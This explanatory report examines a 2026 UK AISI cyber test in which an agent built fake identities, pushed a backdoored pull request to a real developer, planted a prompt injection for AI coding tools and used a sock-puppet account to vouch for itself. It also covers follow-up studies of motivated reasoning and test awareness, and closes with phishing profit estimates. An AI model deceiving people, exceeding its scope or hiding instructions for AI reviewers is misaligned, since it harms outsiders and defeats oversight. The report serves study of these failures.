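The most common problem is low-quality security reports written by AI. Maintainers told the news outlet Axios that these reports are flooding their inboxes, lack specific details and don't identify genuine errors. A person who lets an agent send them may sincerely want to help, but each report takes time from a maintainer who also has to spot the rare malicious change. An attacker could also send useless reports on purpose to wear a maintainer down before offering to help.

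## The UK government test in which an agent deceived real developers

In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake personas to pressure a software maintainer. AISI, the UK government institute testing the agent, published an account on 4 August.

### How AISI set up the test

AISI tests how well models can hack by giving them challenges on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble a company's. An agent typically has to break into the network and find a protected piece of data, called the flag. AISI runs these tests to learn what a criminal could do with a model before many people can use it.

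AISI compared an older range with a newer, harder one by running seven models across the two between 25 and 28 July, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine stocked with hacking tools, and no person approved its steps. The virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems but let them reach the internet.

AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the misuse classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI normally use to block dangerous activity, to measure what the models could do without them. The instructions did not forbid social engineering. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI acknowledges in its technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do online. AISI also had no live monitoring that could block an action before it took effect.

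### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI later reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. The intervals in the table use the same formula as those for the click trials.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | 95% interval | Actions |
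|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1–15% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% | 19 |

A gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent and otherwise alike, but they were not independent. In one run, a Mythos 5 agent left a working credential for its GitHub account where anyone could find it. Agents in other runs, which had no direct connection to the first, found the credential, took over the account, and then used a shared repository as a message board. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that one agent wrote rules for the others, with advice on not using up a shared request limit and a plea to share any solutions.

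Suppose one agent sets up a false account and four others find and use it. Five runs would then contain unsanctioned actions, although only one agent started the deception. Agents on the same range also shared a fictional setting, so those that searched the web for its vocabulary would have got similar results and could have made the same mistake. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty about each rate.

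The number of actions is even less useful for comparing the models, since most of Mythos 5's came from one long run. The count also depends on how an investigator separates one action from the next. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", because AISI has not shown that it tested both models under the same conditions. AISI doesn't present the figures as a comparison either.

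According to Gooding, code from the run that exposed the credential executed in at least 53 of GitHub's isolated containers, but AISI found no sign that it got any further. GitHub later suspended the account, and the agent appealed while posing as a human.

### The run that lasted 34.5 hours

In the most serious run, as in the others, the agent began by looking for a way into the simulated network. It searched the public internet for words connected with the range's fictional setting and found a GitHub project whose name matched one of them. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the test machine's DNS cache, a record of internet names the computer had recently looked up. Neither developer was connected with AISI.

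The matching name was very weak evidence, because a GitHub search for almost any ordinary word will find a project. The agent still mistook the project for part of the challenge. It wrongly reasoned that a machine inside the range would automatically download the project's next version, and that a malicious version would give it control of that machine. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have infected the computers of people who worked on the project or later installed the program, without bringing the agent any closer to the flag.

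The agent then collected the two developers' email addresses, confirmed that one address was in use, and studied the developers' past activity to estimate when its target would be online. It also opened accounts under false names.

The project was myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. Using an account called miraholt31, the agent submitted a pull request that contained a working bug fix and hidden malicious code. After being caught, it replaced the malicious code twice. On another of the maintainer's projects, it filed a bug report containing a prompt injection aimed at AI coding assistants.

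It also wrote to both developers directly, under invented identities, and sent five messages through a file-transfer service. Two carried malicious files, and it used the other three to try to persuade the maintainer to accept the pull request and release a new version. AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened any of them.

A computer science student then posted a public warning on the project's page that the pull request contained malware. Posting as miraholt31, the agent denied this. It also used a second account to pose as "Lena Brandt", an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork. "Brandt" claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and miraholt31 thanked her for the independent verification. According to a summary of the model's reasoning reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that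 it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

Summaries like this one are weaker evidence than the comments themselves. When AISI wrote its August report, it didn't have the model's full reasoning, only a version condensed by a smaller Anthropic model. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, notes AISI's caution that the condensed version may be less faithful. According to The Record, the smaller model at one point stopped summarising, refused to help with plans involving social engineering, then resumed. But the deception is plain from the public posts, in which an agent that controlled two accounts used one to praise the other's work.

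When these denials didn't settle the matter, the agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote the history of its code changes and claimed the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. It also considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer closed the pull request without accepting it.

### The student and the maintainer

Sinan Can Demir, a student, recognised the malware and gave the warning, and the maintainer refused the change. In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with both catching the malicious code and refusing it. Reuters identified Demir, then 24 and studying at the University of Texas at Dallas, in an investigation that Carrier Management republished.

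Demir happened to be there because he was looking for open-source projects to contribute to for his portfolio, after more than 20 companies had turned him down for summer internships. He tested the suspicious code in an isolated container. The test briefly let the agent run commands there, but the agent didn't get out of the container or obtain any credentials.

He told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his conclusion with Claude, the chatbot made by the same company as the model he was arguing with, and stood by it. He said he had assumed that miraholt31 was a person "because it was clearly lying to me". He did not know he was dealing with an AI until AISI contacted him.

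SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the maintainer confirmed the malware when closing the pull request. The maintainer might have found it without Demir's help, but nobody can know because the warning came before the decision. A project has little protection if it depends on a job-seeker happening to read its pull requests.

### How AISI found out

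On the morning of 28 July, AISI's own security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. They declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

An unusual connection triggered the alert, and AISI had no monitoring for an agent that deceived people. The unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July before anyone at AISI noticed, and it could have gone on longer if the run's traffic had looked ordinary.

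Staff then reviewed all the runs, which contained 212,840 messages, using automated scans and expert reading. AISI also suspended access across the organisation to four models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It told the two companies that made the models, as well as GitHub, Demir and the developers. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and it helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind.

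Demir and the developers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The Braunschweig phishing trial also lacked individual consent, but its researchers had to get the plan approved first. AISI had not planned to involve outsiders, so no one had weighed the risk to them in the same way. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, and got no immediate reply.

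### The task that ruled out its own solution

The agent was trying to solve the challenge, which AISI had made harder by mistakenly giving agents on the newer range the prompt written for the older one. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt's rules put the machine that agents were supposed to use to enter the network out of scope. An agent that obeyed could not take the intended route, but it could report that the task seemed impossible or look for another way in.

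AISI says there is good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" solutions. That fits the 34.5-hour run, in which the agent kept adding methods as earlier ones failed. It would also help explain why the incident happened on a range that AISI was still trying out.

But the prompt error can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The error may still have made such actions more likely. To measure its effect, AISI would have to compare how often the same model took such actions on the same range with the wrong prompt and with the right one. Its summary of the incident doesn't give those two rates, and the comparison would be very uncertain anyway, because only nine Mythos 5 runs were affected and some of them were connected.

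The error also explains why the agent was under pressure to find another route better than it explains why the agent chose the route it did. Declaring one machine off limits doesn't make it acceptable to invent a German engineer. The agent might have treated everyone it met as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later tested this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

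Another possible cause is that AISI did not tell the models to leave real people alone. It had thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably without a rule for every case. Human security testers normally get a written list of the systems they may attack, and some contracts forbid deceiving staff. AISI now thinks that clearer limits in the prompt could help, including explicitly discouraging agents from deceiving real people. That seems sensible and is easy to do, but an agent can disobey a prompt, and one that misjudges which people are real could break the rule while appearing to follow it.

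### Should AISI have expected it?

Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents with no restrictions on their network access. He called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising to me", given that access and the disabled classifiers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible.

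AISI accepts part of this, saying that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. But it also says that the agent's actions were more severe than anything it had anticipated, and that it had not seen an agent deceive a real person so seriously without prompting before.

All 122 runs had open internet access, which made the incident possible, but AISI found nothing out of bounds in 112 of them. Even so, if each run had an independent 2% chance of an unsanctioned action, the chance of at least one in 122 runs would be about 91%. An organisation that plans more than a hundred runs therefore has to prepare for behaviour that is unlikely in any single run. AISI had also had a recent warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out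 of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Willison's criticism is more convincing about whether agents would attack something real than about the form the attack took. In the OpenAI case, and in the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the agents exploited technical weaknesses and did not try to deceive people. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had documented AI deception before, but it was aimed at automated graders. Someone reading the news in mid-July could reasonably have predicted a break-in without predicting the deception involving Lena Brandt.

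OpenAI's agents escaped, Anthropic's had internet access by accident and AISI's had it on purpose, but Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks all three cases share a simpler failure, because nobody was monitoring the agents properly. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, agrees that live monitoring should have been in place but still calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice". He is more troubled that models from several developers keep using methods nobody authorised, even though the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

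### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that AISI has made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and can resume most of its evaluations.

AISI has tightened control of internet access, which its staff must now justify for each evaluation. Of its changes, this one would most likely have prevented the attack on myNetwork. An agent may need to download a tool from GitHub, but it rarely needs to open an account there and post comments. AISI learns less about what a real attacker could do from a range without any internet access, so it is trying to restrict the agents without making the tests unrealistic.

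AISI has also introduced monitoring that can flag or block actions during an evaluation. The agent's activity lasted 34.5 hours from the first false account to the comments by "Brandt", so a monitor would have had many chances to intervene. Timing would matter because a monitor can't recall an email that has already been sent, though it can still block later ones.

The third change is to the design of the tests. AISI now assumes that a capable model may overstep its task, and limits in advance what the model could do if that happened. Additional checks are meant to ensure that each challenge can be solved within the rules. These checks would have caught the mixed-up prompts, but not the runs that went wrong with correct prompts.

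Similar behaviour may have gone unnoticed in earlier tests, so AISI also began scanning about 40,000 past runs for it. METR is reviewing the July incident independently.

### What the incident shows about an agent's ability to deceive

The agent carried out all the stages of a targeted attack without human help. It chose a target, researched two developers, created fake identities, made contact, argued with a sceptic and asked for the harmful change. It kept going for a day and a half, adjusting its story when somebody challenged it. Earlier experiments had tested these stages separately or had people write detailed instructions for them.

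Like the profiling systems in the earlier experiments, the agent was weakest at connecting facts to the right person. It gathered accurate information about two developers who had nothing to do with its task. An attacker would have wasted the effort, but the developers still faced a real attack.

It is much less clear how persuasive the agent was. The deception failed in the only case where AISI knows the outcome. For no successes in one attempt, the formula used above gives an interval of 0% to 79%, which is too wide to be informative. Demir's moment of doubt suggests that the second account added some pressure even on someone who had already recognised the malware. He also believed both accounts were people, but he had no particular reason to suspect otherwise.

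AISI also did not give a skilled person the same 34.5 hours and target, so the incident can't show whether an agent is better or worse at this than a human attacker. A person might have written more convincing comments, or seen within minutes that myNetwork had nothing to do with the test. Jia Tan's success with XZ isn't a fair comparison, because miraholt31 was a new account asking for a quick decision. A fair test would need maintainers who had agreed to occasional deception, and a group of human attackers with the same time and information as the agents.

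The incident is also weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI had removed filters that the public versions of such models have, and the agents had been asked to hack. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The test conditions mostly affect whether a model will attempt such a deception. They give less reason to doubt that it can, because the model used abilities it already had to write the comments, keep the two identities apart and answer Demir's objections.

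## Why the agent did it: the two follow-up investigations

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the July incident. Both examined alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Both also had a stake in the answer, since Anthropic made the model and AISI ran the test.

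There are four main explanations for what the agent did. It may have honestly mistaken the developers for part of the exercise. It may have reached that conclusion because it wanted a reason to carry on, which the AISI researchers call "motivated reasoning". It may have kept trying anything it could because the task was nearly impossible. Or it may have attacked because nobody had told it not to. Several could be true at once.

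### How AISI rebuilt the incident

A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long task the software around it periodically replaces the full record with a summary of the work so far. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI used these summaries to rerun the incident with different information. They took the agent's record from just before it submitted the malicious pull request, summarized it in the usual way, edited the summary and had a model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another language model simulated the result of each action, based on what the original run had found, so nothing reached the internet.

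The original summary called the developers "personas", so an early guess that they were simulated could have passed from one summary to the next as fact. The researchers replaced that wording in all their runs. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent had found the project only through a coincidence of names, that the developers were outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people.

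They ran ten models this way, 225 times each, with 0 to 16 clarifications. In 42% of the runs, the model continued the attack, meaning it harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to. Models that stopped usually left their earlier work in place, even though the agent had already posted a bug report containing a prompt injection.

In separate copies of the same situation, the researchers asked each model direct questions, including whether the maintainer was real, whether attacking was within the scope of the task, and whether the attack would harm a real person.

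### Telling the agent that the maintainer was real

Correcting the agent did not stop the attack, which suggests that it had not simply made a mistake. Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope when the summary included about four clarifications, but it still attacked in all 25 runs with all 16. The 95% interval for the attack rate is 87% to 100%, using the same formula as for the click trials.

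Mythos 5 answered the questions and carried out the attacks in separate runs, so no single run included both an admission of harm and an attack. Asking about harm also raises a subject the model might otherwise never bring up. When models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Part of the gap between answers and actions may therefore come from models that never considered the maintainer, which is a different fault from considering the maintainer and attacking anyway.

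The edited summary was also odd because it still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, alongside new statements that the attack would hurt outsiders and wouldn't help find the flag. A model could have followed the list and paid little attention to those statements. That would weaken the claim that Mythos 5 understood the harm, but it would hardly excuse the attack, because an agent on a long task has to notice when its own plan has become unacceptable.

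Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed. Four were Anthropic's (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two were OpenAI's (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between the answers and the attacks only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

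### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. The researchers listed 15 kinds of reason they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared.

| Reason given for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use such assistants |
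| The maintainer's profile invites contributions | 49% | So do many real profiles |
| The program has few downloads | 43% | Most small projects do |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer is the solution |
| The project's theme matches the exercise | 21% | The agent had searched for projects that matched |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that made the attack acceptable, which was that the maintainer wasn't real. If the agent had just been careless, it should sometimes have argued badly that the maintainer was real, but the researchers found no such argument. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think the most likely "motivation" was to complete the assigned task.

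The comparison between models is weaker than it looks because all 15 reasons support the answer "simulated", so a model that answers "real" would rarely give any of them. Mythos 5's high count therefore partly reflects how often it got the answer wrong.

Two further experiments are more informative. In the first, the researchers told each model to investigate the maintainer for several turns before answering. Mythos 5 always concluded that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. In the second, the researchers returned to the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications and asked the model their questions after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task.

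New evidence doesn't seem to account for that shift. The researchers had Opus 5 review what the agent had seen during each of the 25 runs. Opus 5 judged that the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the task in 18 runs, was neutral in six and supported a link in one.

An honest mistake shouldn't become more frequent as the evidence against it accumulates, so these results favour motivated reasoning. But they don't establish what causes it. Language models tend to produce text that fits their context, and a long record of attacking someone may be enough to make "the target is simulated" a more likely answer. The researchers suspect that training favoured models that reason towards whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect, because they don't have detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

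### What the model believed

In August, AISI wrote that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people (quoted by Willison). The later experiments have narrowed the question but not settled it.

The model's written reasoning is mixed on whether the situation was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning from the July run in which the agent concluded that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it kept treating the developers as part of the exercise. In one of the rebuilt runs, Mythos 5 considered hiding instructions in a public discussion. It described the set-up as "presumably staged" and, in the same sentence, noted that another user in the discussion was real.

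Mythos 5 may not have acted on one steady belief. Its answers varied with how much it had read, how long it had been attacking and whether anyone had asked. The AISI researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what produces its actions, and the answers to their questions come from the same model. The July comments by "Lena Brandt" don't show what the agent believed either, because an agent that took the maintainer for a character in an exercise could have written the same thing.

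### What a direct order changed

In July, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. To see whether an order would have helped, the AISI researchers ran Mythos 5 another 25 times with all 16 clarifications and an extra section in the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". In that section, they also told the agent to undo what it had already done to the developers. Mythos 5 attacked in three of the 25 runs (12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%).

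The order cut the attacks from 25 out of 25 to 3 out of 25. The other clarifications had already included the facts and the statement that the developers were out of scope, so the direct order apparently made the difference. This is good evidence that missing instructions contributed to the incident, and it supports AISI's plan to state limits more clearly in future tests.

It also shows that an order isn't enough. AISI points out that such rules normally appear in the operator's prompt, which a model may follow more strictly than its own notes. The July runs give some reason to doubt that it will. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs whose prompt mistakenly ruled out the intended route, the agent tried it anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Trying it would have harmed no outsider, but the agents couldn't have known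 that the ban was an error.

### Eight models and a hundred stalled tasks

The rebuilt incident starts in the middle of an attack. To find out how often models would begin one, the AISI researchers automatically generated 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each gave the model a target it was allowed to attack and notes on a long series of failed attempts. The researchers measured whether the model would target outsiders, such as open-source maintainers, and how far it would go, up to trying to deliver malicious code to them.

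| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
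| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A nearly impossible task isn't enough on its own to explain why the agent attacked, because all eight models faced the same dead ends and their rates ranged from 0% to 60%. It may still have contributed. Measuring its effect would require giving the same models a solvable version of each challenge, and AISI's researchers report no such comparison.

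The reasons in the last column matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not the harm to outsiders. Its zero rate may therefore be due more to limited ability than to unwillingness. The researchers make a similar point about the rise in rates from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. If a model stops only because it gets stuck, a more capable successor will stop less often.

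Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs (27%). That rate is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of the runs and might have gone further with more space.

The starting point made a large difference. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of these runs, but it attacked frequently in the rebuilt incident, where it took over an attack that Mythos 5 had begun. An agent that would rarely start such an attack may still continue one it finds in its notes. That matters especially for the July runs, because agents in some of them had picked up an account and instructions left by another agent.

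### Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic reviewed all nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, focusing on the one that targeted myNetwork. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

According to XenoSpectrum, the main run ended only when the agent reached the limit on how much text it could process. The other eight runs show that the behaviour wasn't limited to one project. In six of them, the agent repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to hide instructions for the reviewer. The runs also included a fake payment confirmation page for spreading malware and an attempt to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. None of these attempts is known to have led to a break-in.

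Anthropic considers the case about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It judges that the July agent strayed somewhat less from its task, because the agent had tried permitted methods first. But the July agent deceived people in a way that the agents in the earlier cases hadn't. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it assessed in September.

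Calling the agent dishonest doesn't require that it knew the developers were real. It posted its own writing as a second opinion and described malicious code as an accident, although its own plans showed that both claims were false. If it believed the reader was simulated, that would affect how blameworthy or dangerous we should consider its statements, but they would still be false, and the task hadn't called for them.

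### Better training, or better at spotting tests?

Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about why: Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

Those positions differ in emphasis but are compatible. Saying that training "may have contributed" leaves room for other causes, and AISI doesn't deny that training improved. It concludes that its results aren't enough to confidently attribute the decline to better alignment, because the newer models also recognised tests much more often. Neither organisation has an experiment that shows what caused the decline.

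The evidence that recognizing a test affected the models' behavior comes from their reasoning. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it far more often, and the AISI researchers found from reading transcripts that this suspicion generally led a model not to attack. They think it may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did well in the rebuilt incident.

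The most direct evidence about training comes from Anthropic's September work, in which adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. However, the experiment measured reasoning, not attacks, and a model might recognise that test too.

Comparing only runs in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test may not separate the two causes, because a model's reasoning may not mention everything that affects its behaviour. When the AISI researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the purpose of the task had been, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question itself probably prompted some of those answers, but a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one.

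OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which describes tests before that model's release, reports that Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. So newer models aren't generally safer in this respect, and the decline among Anthropic's models needs its own explanation.

### What a simulation can show about real people

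Repeating the July incident on unsuspecting developers would be irresponsible, so all of these experiments used simulated developers. But if a model correctly concludes that its surroundings are fake, its attack harms nobody, and the result may be weak evidence of how it would treat a real person.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example. In 89% of its runs on the 100 challenges, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the other models. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate might therefore overestimate how often it would attack on the real internet. AISI excluded the model from its main results on the rebuilt incident for this reason. By contrast, a model that behaves well because it suspects an alignment test will look safer than it is.

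The rates also depend heavily on the design of the simulation. In a different replication that Anthropic described in September, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's 100 challenges, the rates were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 60% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than its successors in both tests, but the successors' rates were 30 or more times as high in the replication Anthropic described as in AISI's challenges.

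AISI used Opus 5 to simulate the world and classify the results, although Opus 5 was also one of the models under test. A habit or blind spot in Opus 5 could have affected all three roles.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model states that nothing is real. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, and models in Anthropic's incidents made the same mistake about real systems. OpenAI found that models described their surroundings as simulated in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. A rule such as "attack only if the target is simulated" gives little protection if the model applies it wrongly. The attacks in AISI's simulations also broke the rules of the task, and would have been misconduct even in an exercise.

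That argument justifies investigating every such attack and fixing its causes before a model gets access to real people. The simulated rates are still not estimates of how often real people would be attacked. All the runs involved hacking challenges with the models' cyber filters switched off, and AISI's researchers present no evidence about how far their findings apply to other kinds of work.

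## What automation changes for attackers, and what has been observed

An agent that can research a target and write a tailored message for a few cents should, in theory, lead attackers to go after many people who weren't worth the effort before. Attackers use AI, and security agencies reported a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, but those reports are mostly about software breaking into computer systems without deceiving anyone. There is much less evidence about phishing, and the best-known statistic on it almost certainly comes from emails sent to 26 university volunteers.

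### When an attack pays

Suppose an attacker spends c on each target and gains v from each victim, and a share p of the targets become victims. On average, the attacker makes pv − c per target. Fixed costs aside, the attack therefore pays when

p > c/v

As an invented example, suppose each victim loses $500 and each tailored message costs the attacker $5 to produce. The attack pays only if it fools more than 1% of targets. If an agent cuts the cost fiftyfold, to $0.10, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or one target in 5,000. Targeting a cautious person who has a 0.5% chance of being fooled would then earn the attacker $2.40 on average, instead of losing $2.50.

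People with little money also become worth targeting. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who spends $5 per message profits only if each victim loses more than $1,000. Cutting the cost to ten cents per message lowers that threshold to $20.

The model predicts the biggest change for tailored attacks on ordinary people and small organisations, which used to cost too much for what they brought in. Generic phishing changes less, because sending the same text to millions of people already cost almost nothing per message. Automation also matters less to a group that hopes to steal a fortune from a single company, as in the Binance theft, because it doesn't need cheap labour.

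An attacker also has to recover any fixed costs, such as building the tool. With a fixed cost F, the attacker needs F/(pv − c) targets to break even. In the example, a $10,000 tool would require about 4,200 targets at a 0.5% success rate.

### An estimate of an attacker's profits

Heiding and colleagues used the click-through rates from their 101-person trial to estimate what phishing earns per hour of human work. Their calculation amounts to

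profit per hour = (mpq − C)/t − w

where m is the money from a successful attack, p is the click-through rate, q is the share of clicks that lead to money, C is the running cost per email, t is the human time per email in hours, and w is the hourly wage the attacker could earn in an ordinary job.

They set m at $136, an average from an industry website, and C at five cents for AI emails and one cent for the others. For q, they used the marketing rates mentioned earlier, with 2.35% as the medium value. They assumed 15 minutes of work for each generic email, 30 minutes for each expert email and one minute for each fully automated one. The table gives their results for the medium value of q.

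| Type of email | Profit per hour at the average US wage ($34.55) | Profit per hour at the global average wage ($2.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human expert | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
| AI, fully automated | $65.70 | $98.00 |
| AI, checked by people | $7.40 | $39.70 |

A negative figure means the attacker would earn more in an ordinary job. Human checking reduced profit because it took time and hardly raised the click-through rate.

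The researchers conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Ratios like this are unstable when the smaller profit is close to zero. At the global wage, the automated emails earn about 80 times as much per hour as the expert emails at the medium value of q, and about 36 times as much at the high value. At the US wage, the ratio is not meaningful because the experts lose money.

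The assumed working times are a bigger problem. In the trial, everyone in the generic group received one identical email, and everyone in the expert group received another. A fraudster who sends one email to thousands of people doesn't spend 15 or 30 minutes on each recipient. If the human time per recipient is close to zero for all three types, the same figures give a profit per email of about $0.36 for the generic email, $1.72 for the expert email and $1.67 for the AI emails. The AI emails then earn between four and five times as much as the generic email, and slightly less than the expert email. This comparison favours the expert, whose single email suited an unusually uniform audience, but it shows that most of the fiftyfold advantage comes from assuming that people write every email separately.

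The result also depends on the click-through rate. With the Braunschweig trial's 10.4% instead of the 54%, the automated emails' profit at the global wage falls from $98 to about $15 an hour, and at the US wage it becomes a loss of about $18 an hour. With the 2.78% that Hoxhunt's agent achieved, the profit at the global wage is about eight cents an hour.

Building the tool took about 260 hours, which the researchers value at $16,120. At the global wage, an attacker would need 2,832 targets to recover this with the high value of q, 9,878 with the medium value and 45,860 with the low value. The Braunschweig click-through rate would raise the medium figure to about 66,000. The researchers say that AI beats human experts in groups of around 5,000 whatever the value of q, but this conflicts with their break-even figures. With the medium value, the AI tool is still losing money at 5,000 targets,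 while the experts make a small profit.

Some of the assumptions could make the profit estimate too low. The researchers chose $136 to represent ordinary consumer fraud, but an attack on a company can bring in far more. AI agents can also now do much of the programming, so a similar tool would probably cost less to build today. However, the researchers left out the time an attacker needs to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes the profits look too high.

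### Costs that AI doesn't remove

An attacker still has to pay to get messages delivered. Heiding and colleagues estimate this cost at one cent per email, which covers replacing web domains that spam filters have started to block. Delivery costs more when the attack needs an established account or a bought identity. If these costs come to $1 per target in the invented example, cutting the cost of research and writing from $5 to $0.10 reduces the total from $6 to $1.10. The threshold then falls about fivefold, from 1.2% to 0.22%, instead of the fiftyfold it would fall if delivery were free.

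Moving stolen money is a cost per victim, not per target. Accomplices who lend their bank accounts want a share, and banks block or reverse some transfers. If moving the money costs k per victim, the condition becomes

p > c/(v − k)

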